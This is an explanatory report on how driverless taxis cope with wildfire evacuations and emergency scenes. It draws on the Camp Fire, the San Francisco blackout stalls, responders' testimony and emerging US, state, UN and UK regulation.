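The best-documented wildfire evacuation is probably that of Paradise, California, on 8 November 2018. The Camp Fire killed 85 people there and in nearby communities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reconstructed the day from more than 2,600 observations, drawn from first responders, radio logs, photographs and videos. Its report, *A Case Study of the Camp Fire* (Maranghides, Link and colleagues, 2023), describes the evacuation of over 40,000 people from Paradise and two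 neighbouring communities. Drives that normally took 25 minutes took several hours, and some journeys took ten hours or more.

The fire started at about 6:20 a.m. and reached the community of Concow by 7:30. By 8:00 its embers were starting spot fires in Paradise, another 6 km to the southwest. The main front arrived about 40 minutes after the first spot fires. The town had planned to evacuate a few zones at a time, but NIST's *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations* explains that 30 spot fires across Paradise forced everyone to leave at once.

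Road conditions changed faster than any map made in advance could show. In a talk on the same study, Maranghides and Link (2023) reported that fire affected at least two of the four main roads out of town for 68% of the time between 8:00 a.m. and 2:15 p.m. Official information was also sometimes late or wrong. The first evacuation warning for Paradise named the west side of a road instead of the east, and 14 minutes passed before orders specified the exact zones. For at least 46 minutes, the police and the town were evacuating all of Paradise while the fire commander's requests covered only selected zones. The west-east error does not seem to have delayed anyone's warning, but a fleet operator that copied official zones into its cars' maps would have copied the errors too.

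The Los Angeles Times (2018) reports that cell towers in Paradise went dead and police radios were crippled, so remote assistance for self-driving cars might have been unavailable. The roads gridlocked within an hour of the first evacuation order, the newspaper reports, and firefighters, police, bureaucrats and politicians rushed to the jammed junctions to get traffic moving. A car that obeyed only people in police uniform might have ignored some of them.

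Maranghides and Link list five tactics that responders used to protect people on the roads. Each would require something different from a driverless car.

| What responders did | What a driverless car would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Escorted people out in convoys | Follow the vehicle ahead, even off its planned route |
| Filled road space in areas that were not burning | Join a queue that might not lead to its destination |
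| Redirected traffic as the fire and congestion changed | Change its route whenever officers changed theirs |
| Reversed inbound lanes | Drive against the direction stored in its map |
| Used parking lots as temporary refuges | Accept an unplanned stop and leave when told to |

Contraflow is only one of these tactics. A car that passed every contraflow test could still fail in Paradise by continuing to its passenger's destination when told to pull into a supermarket car park.

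Human drivers blocked roads too. The NIST team identified 235 abandoned vehicles, 42% of which had not burned, and found that such vehicles hindered both evacuees and arriving responders. In January 2025, people fleeing the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles also left their cars on the road, and a bulldozer pushed them aside so that fire engines could pass. A driverless taxi might be able to move out of the way after its passenger had fled on foot, but it would have to find a path through the other abandoned cars. If it froze, it would have to be pushed aside too.

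### How much contraflow helps

Reversing a freeway's inbound lanes increases the outbound traffic it can carry, but less than doubles it. Hurricane planners have estimated that a freeway with two lanes each way carries about 3,000 vehicles an hour outbound in an evacuation, 3,900 with one inbound lane reversed (30% more) and 5,000 with both reversed (67% more). These are planning estimates, but the 3,000 figure, or 1,500 per lane, is close to the peak of 1,445 vehicles per lane per hour on Interstate 26 during Hurricane Floyd.

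The gain from reversing lanes also depends on the roads downstream. More than nine miles from Paradise, 17 lanes fed into seven at bottlenecks, and the queues reached back into the town. Once those seven lanes were full, reversing another lane in town would not have gotten more cars through them.

A reversed lane can still save lives because it gives cars somewhere to wait away from the fire. At 7.5 m per car, a reversed lane nine miles long holds about 1,900 queued cars. A driverless taxi that refuses to enter that lane leaves its passenger closer to the flames, along with everyone behind it who can't get past. Counting vehicles per hour at the far end would not measure this benefit.

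### What a traffic simulation has to assume

Traffic simulations can estimate how driverless cars would change an evacuation. They usually model an automated car as an ordinary car that reacts faster and can follow more closely, which is reasonable for a normal freeway. In an evacuation, though, the result depends much more on whether the modeller assumes that the cars obey improvised directions.

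Suppose the one open lane carries 1,445 vehicles an hour, about 2.5 seconds apart, and 2% of them are driverless taxis. If each taxi follows the car in front one second more closely than a human would, the average gap shrinks by 0.02 seconds and the lane carries about 0.8% more traffic.

Suppose 5% of the taxis freeze when an officer waves them into the reversed lane, and each one blocks it for ten minutes. On average, one vehicle in 1,000 then freezes. The lane carries 1,000 vehicles in about 42 minutes and then stops for ten, which cuts its flow by 19%. If each stop lasts 40 minutes, the flow falls by almost half.

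The taxi percentages are all invented, and the loss would be smaller if drivers could use the shoulder to pass a stopped car. But a simulation that assumes perfect obedience sets this loss to zero. Its result may show what well-behaved driverless cars could add to an evacuation, but it can't be evidence that today's cars would behave that way. A modeller should at least report results for several freezing rates and blocking times. The power cut in San Francisco gives some idea of how long a blockage can last.

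### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software was already correctly designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

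According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, traffic signals began to fail at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

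The city described the evening differently in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later summarised a public hearing on the outage. The counts measure different things.

| What was counted | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed | More than 7,000 | Waymo |
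| Waymo cars that drove in the affected area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more, logged as needing outside help | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars that people had to retrieve by hand | At least 63 | SFCTA |
| Incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42, against 6 the Saturday before | SFMTA |

The seven thousand successful crossings would presumably include any car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed. If all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, up to 23% of the crossings could have followed a long stop. The true share is lower, because Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion and other people's erratic driving. The company also says that over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

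SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is impossible if only 829 were in the area. It seems to have counted each stop as a separate car.

The delays to emergency crews are harder to dispute. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building. At 5:32 p.m. the city had messaged driverless car companies to avoid that area, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo. Dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, and one lasted 53 minutes.

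One of the city's records also fits poorly with Waymo's timeline, though a single car may not be notable to a company with hundreds on the road. At 2:20 p.m., well over two hours before the surge in requests, firefighters reached the substation fire that had caused the power cut and had to spend time moving a Waymo that was blocking traffic.

Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspension stops new rides but does not clear cars that are already stuck, so an operator that waits until its cars are blocking junctions has waited too long. In a fast wildfire, the delay could matter much more.

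Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their phone connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo has since blamed a backlog of requests, and its explanation to the commission does not mention lost phone service. If that is right, most of the stopped cars had correctly identified the dark signal and had a rule for handling it, but were waiting for approval to apply it.

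Smith also noticed in images from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may help a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is further down the queue. To clear such a jam, someone has to treat the cars as a group and decide which one moves first.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars send requests less often. These changes address the cause that Waymo identified, but it is not clear that either would help if the next surge came from officers' directions, because marking a region as blacked out does not help a car interpret an officer's signals.

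### The queue for remote assistance

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help every five minutes, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. That makes 200 requests a minute, and one assistant can answer two a minute. The company therefore needs 100 assistants, all constantly busy, to keep the queue from growing.

The 70 or so assistants Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026 could answer 140 requests a minute. The backlog would grow by 60 a minute if the cars kept sending requests at the same rate, but it levels off because a waiting car does not send another. The table assumes that each car drives for five minutes after an answer before it needs the next one.

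| Assistants available | Time per answer | Average wait for an assistant | Cars stopped at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 30 seconds | Almost none | About 90 |
| 70 | 30 seconds | 1.6 minutes | 300 |
| 70 | 60 seconds | 8.3 minutes | 650 |
| 35 | 30 seconds | 8.8 minutes | 650 |

With 70 assistants, the fleet completes 140 cycles per minute of driving and waiting, so each of the 1,000 cars takes 7.1 minutes per cycle. Driving takes five of those minutes and the assistant's answer takes half a minute, which leaves 1.6 minutes of waiting for an assistant. Each car is therefore stationary for 2.1 minutes per cycle, or 30% of the time.

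Doubling the time per answer makes the wait five times as long. This is a danger in an emergency, because stopped cars cause congestion, and assistants take longer to assess a congested junction. The last row shows the effect of sharing assistants between cities. If half of them are busy elsewhere, San Francisco has 35.

The request rate matters just as much. If the cars sent requests every 20 minutes instead of every five, 25 assistants would be enough. Marking a region as blacked out lowers the request rate and is cheaper than hiring more assistants.

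Nobody outside the companies has the figures needed for this calculation. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters to seven developers, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo also declined at first to say how many cars had stalled in the power cut, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the count three weeks later, but at the hearing in March it still would not say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

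### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, this time with the traffic signals working, after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of cars stalled in the traffic and that crews had to tow several that ran out of charge while idling.

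Reports differ on how many cars were affected. KQED, a local broadcaster, reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked parking for hours. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* gives a figure of about a dozen. Some reports may have counted only the cars that needed help, but none of them includes a counting method.

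Waymo blamed severe congestion, crowds and unplanned road closures. Human drivers were stuck in the congestion too. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* describes crippling traffic across the city and public questions about the city's crowd control. But Underscore SF, a local website, cites reporting by SFGate that the authorities had announced many of the closures weeks in advance. If so, Waymo could have added at least those closures to its maps beforehand, which it could not do for closures improvised during a wildfire.

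Tests of gestures and cones would not reveal the problem of flat batteries. Suppose a stationary car uses 4 kilowatts (an invented figure) for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. With 20 kilowatt-hours left in its battery, it would last five hours, but most of the evacuation of Paradise took about six. An operator could reduce the risk by sending only well-charged cars into an area under a fire warning, and by letting a stationary car switch off whatever it doesn't need.

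### Testing a whole evacuation

Waymo's published collision tests, Mcity's assessment and the Chinese track and simulation standards mostly concern how one car handles a particular situation. As published, none of them covers a full wildfire evacuation, with smoke, failing phone networks, changing road closures and a whole fleet on the road for hours.

In 2016, more than 100 first responders in Paradise took part in an exercise that included contraflow on Skyway, one of the main roads out of town. The imagined fire was not much like the Camp Fire, but Maranghides and colleagues concluded that the training made the real evacuation more efficient and effective. This suggests that an exercise can be useful without predicting the next fire, though it is less certain that self-driving software would transfer its training to a different fire as well as the police did.

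Koopman has proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. SFMTA wants regulators to require operators to test their emergency plans with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. In a tabletop exercise, the people in charge talk through an imagined emergency. This could reveal that nobody would answer the hotline, but it couldn't reveal that a car's planning software prevents it from using the oncoming lane.

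An operator could test its remote assistance without any cars by sending its staff the requests from 20 December, first at their original speed and then at three times that speed, and measuring how long each request waited for an answer. It could add calls from dispatchers and check whether the staff found the car blocking an ambulance. On a track, it could cut the cars' phone connection and see whether they clear the lane by themselves.

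Smith and the law professor Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that also covers overwhelmed retrieval crews and mass dependence on automated vehicles. If many residents of a town had given up their own cars for driverless taxis, suspending the service at the first sign of fire would keep the roads clearer but leave some people without a way out. A full test would therefore have to count the people who never got a ride as well as the cars that blocked the road.

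## Responders' testimony and what regulators now require

Police officers, firefighters and paramedics lose time to stuck driverless cars, and crash reports leave out most of it. Since 2025, responders have described these delays to researchers, city officials and federal regulators. Governments have begun to write rules in response, but most require plans, phone lines and geofences, and hardly any require a company to show that its cars can follow an officer's directions.

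### How officials gave their evidence

For its December 2025 report, PERF spoke to police officials from Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and used remarks they had made at its meetings. The report names six of them. None is a firefighter or paramedic, and they spoke before the San Francisco power cut.

The officials complained that the cars struggled with irregular street closures and did not always respond properly to officers directing traffic. But they had not found the cars more dangerous to the public than human drivers. Deputy Chief Nicole Jones, who described the Waymo that drove into a motorcade's lane, thought the industry was doing "a pretty good job" overall.

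Some of the difficulties are on the police side. Lieutenant William White of Austin said the companies readily offer training, but his department is so short-staffed that officers struggle to attend. Jones doubted that officers would remember 50 sets of instructions if 50 companies operated in one city. Commander Craig Valenzuela of Los Angeles wants the companies to create one set of standards and one call centre.

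Fire and emergency officials spoke at public meetings in 2026. In March, San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on the power cut, where Waymo's staff answered questions. In April, Austin's responders showed videos of stuck cars at a city meeting. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, relays the magazine WIRED's account of a private meeting with federal regulators in March. Officials may speak more frankly in private, but there is no public transcript to check the account against.

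### Who moves a stuck car

Early one Sunday in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video, which Waymo and the police confirmed. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby and stopped sideways across the street while attempting a U-turn. An officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the car's side to contact Waymo's specialists. The officer took about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly a minute more to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. According to Waymo, the episode lasted less than three minutes.

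Futurism reported that the ambulance driver had to reverse and take another route. Police told Axios that the delay had no serious consequences, and a spokesperson for the emergency medical service said its crews are trained to deal with driverless cars that stop. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called the blockage "an unacceptable operational failure". The ambulance could get round the Waymo because Austin has a grid of streets, but there might be no detour in a hill town with one open road.

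A minute and a half is quick for a manual rescue, but it depended on a Waymo specialist responding at once. An officer could have waited far longer during the power cut, when one call to the company's hotline lasted 53 minutes.

At the San Francisco hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, objected that police officers and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo would free responders to help people in a crisis. Sam Cooper, an incident response specialist at Waymo, said the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's responders through an online programme. Mahmood replied that this would only make responders better at doing Waymo's job.

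Waymo later told the news site SFGate that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars. The company said it does not want this to become the default and prefers its cars to clear the lane on their own. The manual override is worth keeping, since the ambulance in Austin might have been blocked for longer without it. But training makes each rescue faster without making rescues less frequent. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the federal regulator NHTSA, agreed with the cities that crews arriving at an emergency do not bring spare people to drive cars away, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026).

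### What testimony adds to company data

White said that after someone reported an incident, Waymo replied that it had checked its video and the car had operated within its parameters. White then found footage from an officer's body camera that, in White's view, showed the car breaking the law. White told PERF that Waymo was always willing to meet but had never shown the Austin police any video.

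Waymo presumably did its check honestly, but it measured the car against the company's own standard. An officer at the scene knows what the car was supposed to do, including orders the software may have missed. Responders can also report effects of a delay that the car's sensors do not record, such as a longer route to a patient.

Federal crash reports do not fill the gap. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reports of alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from June to December 2025. NHTSA had cut back its reporting rules that June, saying that some kinds of crash seldom led to follow-up. In its summary of his *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act*, the office of California Rep. Kevin Mullin says this change weakened the rules. The bill would require companies to report unplanned stops and their effects on responders.

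Testimony cannot give a failure rate, because responders notice the cars that block them and have little reason to remember those that pull over. They usually cannot tell why a car froze either. Some officials are also asking for new powers. Fox 7 Austin reports that the city wants the state to be able to restrict driverless cars immediately after a serious crash, and wants officers to be able to issue digital tickets. These requests do not make the testimony false, but they give the city a reason to choose videos of the worst incidents.

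The best evidence would combine responders' logs of the time and place of each delay with the car's recording, which the company would have to hand over. An investigator could then find out how each delay affected the response and what caused it.

### The federal letter and "functional insufficiency"

NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems on 8 July. In the letter, Morrison described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other responders. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases", and that failing to detect and respond to them is a "functional insufficiency".

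ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of a road vehicle's intended functionality, covers hazards that arise although nothing in the car has broken. It defines a functional insufficiency as either a gap in the specification, where the developer did not define the right behaviour for some situation, or a limit on performance, where the technology cannot do what the specification requires. The insufficiency can stay hidden until some condition on the road, called a triggering condition, exposes it.

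A lidar that cannot detect an officer through dense smoke has a performance limit, and the smoke is the triggering condition. The Waymo that had to turn back on Interstate 280 may have had a specification gap, if nobody had required its planner to allow driving against the lane's direction. In the Austin crash of May 2026, the car's sensors and brakes apparently worked, but the software did not continue to apply the order to stop while the officer was out of view.

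The letter does not cite the standard, so Morrison may have meant the phrase more loosely. In the standard's sense, the phrase means that the design itself is at fault, so a developer cannot excuse a failure by saying that everything worked as designed. A developer who finds such a weakness must improve the system or restrict where and when it operates, and then show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

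Whether emergencies are edge cases depends partly on the definition. Under Koopman's definition, even a scene that is common on the road can be an edge case for the software. Morrison was rejecting the idea that emergencies are too unusual for developers to be blamed. That is right for fire engines and cones, which a large city fleet must encounter all the time. Freeway contraflow is rare, but it is foreseeable because states have published plans for it.

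The letter names no company or incident, Reuters noted in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check how many cases make up the pattern. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* argues that the letter was plainly aimed at Waymo, which declined to comment. It adds that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue, and that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the letter as a call to action that sets no performance standard.

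### What followed the meetings

Morrison had asked developers to present their solutions by the end of July. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, a speech to automotive engineers on 30 July, Morrison said several had sent plans, one had issued a recall, and the talks so far had been "fruitful". Morrison did not name the companies or describe the plans, so the public cannot tell what they promised or whether they have done it. Waymo's recall over officers' signals came in November, but it stemmed from a crash two months before the letter, and it is unclear what part, if any, the letter played.

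NHTSA is also rewriting its 2017 guidance for developers and plans to cover interactions with emergency responders. That guidance is voluntary, and the national strategy that the Department of Transportation published in September creates no new binding duties either, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). A smaller proposal from October would standardise optional cyan lamps that mark a car as self-driving. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that NHTSA expects the lamps to help responders, who could then tell at a glance whether to look for a driver.

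The most important plan is a binding federal standard for how well a driverless car drives. NHTSA has begun developing tests and has invited companies to its research centre in Ohio. A new consortium with the engineering society SAE is supposed to produce competency standards within a year. Officials told Bloomberg News that they want to finish the federal requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that a safety group objected, saying the consortium should not replace the ordinary process for making binding rules.

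A federal test of hand signals would be hard to design. American law requires safety standards to be objective, and Morrison wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle meets them. That favours a fixed test, perhaps with a mechanical figure that makes the same wave each time. But a developer could tune its software to that figure and still have a car that fails when a tired officer in a dust mask directs it. Mcity randomises its scenarios to prevent this kind of tuning, which leaves manufacturers less certain whether their vehicles will pass. NHTSA could compromise by publishing the range of gestures, distances and lighting in advance and drawing the tests from it at random.

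### A test, a document or a duty

Existing and proposed rules differ in when they apply and in what a company has to prove.

| Rule | What it asks of a company | Form of the demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | A plan for responders; obeying emergency geofences; answering police notices of noncompliance | A document, then duties during and after an event |
| Texas | A state permit and an emergency response plan | Documents |
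| Federal bill, not law | Response guides, a staffed hotline and obeying geofences | Documents and duties during an event |
| UN regulation | A safety management system, tests, a safety case and monitoring | Documents backed by the company's tests, then duties in service |
| Britain | A low risk of breaking traffic law | Approval before use |
| Chinese simulation standard, voluntary | Obeying an officer's gestures | A demonstrated test in simulation |

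California's main requirements come from Assembly Bill 1777, which passed in 2024 and took effect in July 2026. Emergency officials can send a company a geofence message, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic law. Previously, they could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation. The state also updated its requirements for responder plans in April, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

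A notice issued after the event is useful only if an officer has time to write it. In Austin, an officer who wanted to cite a driverless car had to complete a criminal complaint, have a second officer swear to it, and send it to White, who checked the car's ownership. White told PERF that officers did not necessarily want to go through this, and that the police had issued only three complaints, all for impeding traffic. California's notice should be simpler, but an officer running an evacuation is still unlikely to stop and fill one in.

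EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new Texas rules require licensing and emergency response plans. Under Senate Bill 2807, the state law behind the rules, a company declares that its cars can obey traffic law and files a plan that tells responders how to deal with the cars. The plan can save time at the scene, for example by explaining how to tow a car, but it doesn't show that the car can understand a responder.

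The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026), which Mullin introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require more. Companies would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds at all hours, comply with geofence notices within two minutes, and follow any emergency order that a human driver would have to obey. Within two years, the government would set minimum standards for how responders can contact a company, move or disable its cars, reach the people inside and recover video. The standards do not include a test of whether a car follows an officer's wave. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

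The UN regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Countries including the United States, China and Japan voted to adopt it on 24 June 2026. NHTSA lists the regulation's main parts, including the manufacturer's management system, its testing and its monitoring of cars in service, but mentions no specific test of how cars respond to officers' directions. A thorough company could include such tests in its safety case, and a good assessor would ask for them. Morrison considers the framework "not nearly robust enough for US regulations", because it lacks the objective tests that American standards require.

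Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, instead requires a car to be able to travel with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ignoring a police officer who is directing traffic is an offence under the Road Traffic Act 1988, so the duty to obey applies to driverless cars without a special rule. The detailed regulations determine how much proof a company has to provide. Of the rules in the table, only the voluntary Chinese simulation standard has a specific test of obeying an officer.

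*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article in Streetsblog USA, proposes closing this gap by requiring manufacturers to identify the conditions in which normal rules may conflict with emergency directions, then demonstrate what the car does in each. Manufacturers would also have to define what a remote helper may authorise and log each authorisation. Such a rule might have revealed, before the Interstate 280 incident, that Waymo's staff had no way to send a car back against the direction of traffic.

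### Keeping cars out or teaching them to cope

Geofences appeal to regulators because they can work without any improvement in the driving software. ISO 21448 accepts such restrictions as a way to reduce risk. When a building is burning on one city block, keeping driverless cars away is probably the best response, since few of them need to be there.

But the alert has to arrive in time. Austin's dispatch system automatically emails the companies about critical fires, and the city asks them to keep their cars 1,000 feet away for at least an hour. White found that police calls change too quickly for automatic alerts, so the department told companies to watch its feed on the social network X for phrases such as "active shooter". San Francisco asks dispatchers to call the companies whenever they reroute buses, because a shooting may or may not close a whole block. Phoenix police have to phone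 in road closures, which takes time. After the March shooting, Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that it had introduced geofences for significant events, and that these match or exceed the city's request.

Even after a prompt alert, a taxi just outside the boundary could reach the scene well before a two-minute deadline expired. At 25 mph, a car covers 1,000 feet in 27 seconds and 4,400 feet in two minutes. A wildfire moving at the pace of the Camp Fire would cross a 1,000-foot margin in about a minute and a half. In that fire, embers started fires in Paradise about half an hour after the fire reached Concow, 6 km away.

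Some closures are too brief or too mobile for a geofence. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in November to clear debris. The closure moved with their patrol cars, so they could hardly have drawn a new boundary for every stretch of road.

A geofence also cannot help a car that is already inside the area when police close the road. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that on 20 November 2026 a Waymo drove through the tape at a crash scene and got stuck in the junction. Waymo says the empty car had already stopped there when an officer strung tape from a pole to a patrol car's bumper. The tape fell and the Waymo inched forward, then stopped when the officer stepped in front of it and signalled. After the officer contacted Waymo, the car backed up and left by another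 street. If that account is right, obeying the officer's signal mattered more than any geofence.

Ordering cars out of an area can also cause problems. The Waymo that blocked the ambulance in Austin was trying to turn around, and a notice that sends dozens of cars away at once may cause many such turns on streets that responders need. In a wildfire, some of those cars will have passengers trying to escape. Mullin's bill sensibly allows a car to keep driving if it is only leaving the area. But the way out may be a reversed lane with an officer at the entrance, and the exception is of little use to a car that cannot follow the officer's directions.

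Geofences and better software work best together. Suppose 50 taxis would otherwise reach a closed road and one in five would freeze, leaving ten stuck. A geofence that keeps out 90% of the taxis reduces that to one on average, and so does software that freezes only one time in 50. With both, the average is 0.1. The real benefit of using both is probably smaller, because a geofence is most likely to fail in a fast, confused emergency, when the software also has the most trouble.

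A regulator could test a geofence without staging an emergency. It could send an unannounced notice, record where every car is two minutes later, and then put an officer in the road to check whether the cars still inside the boundary follow the officer's directions out.
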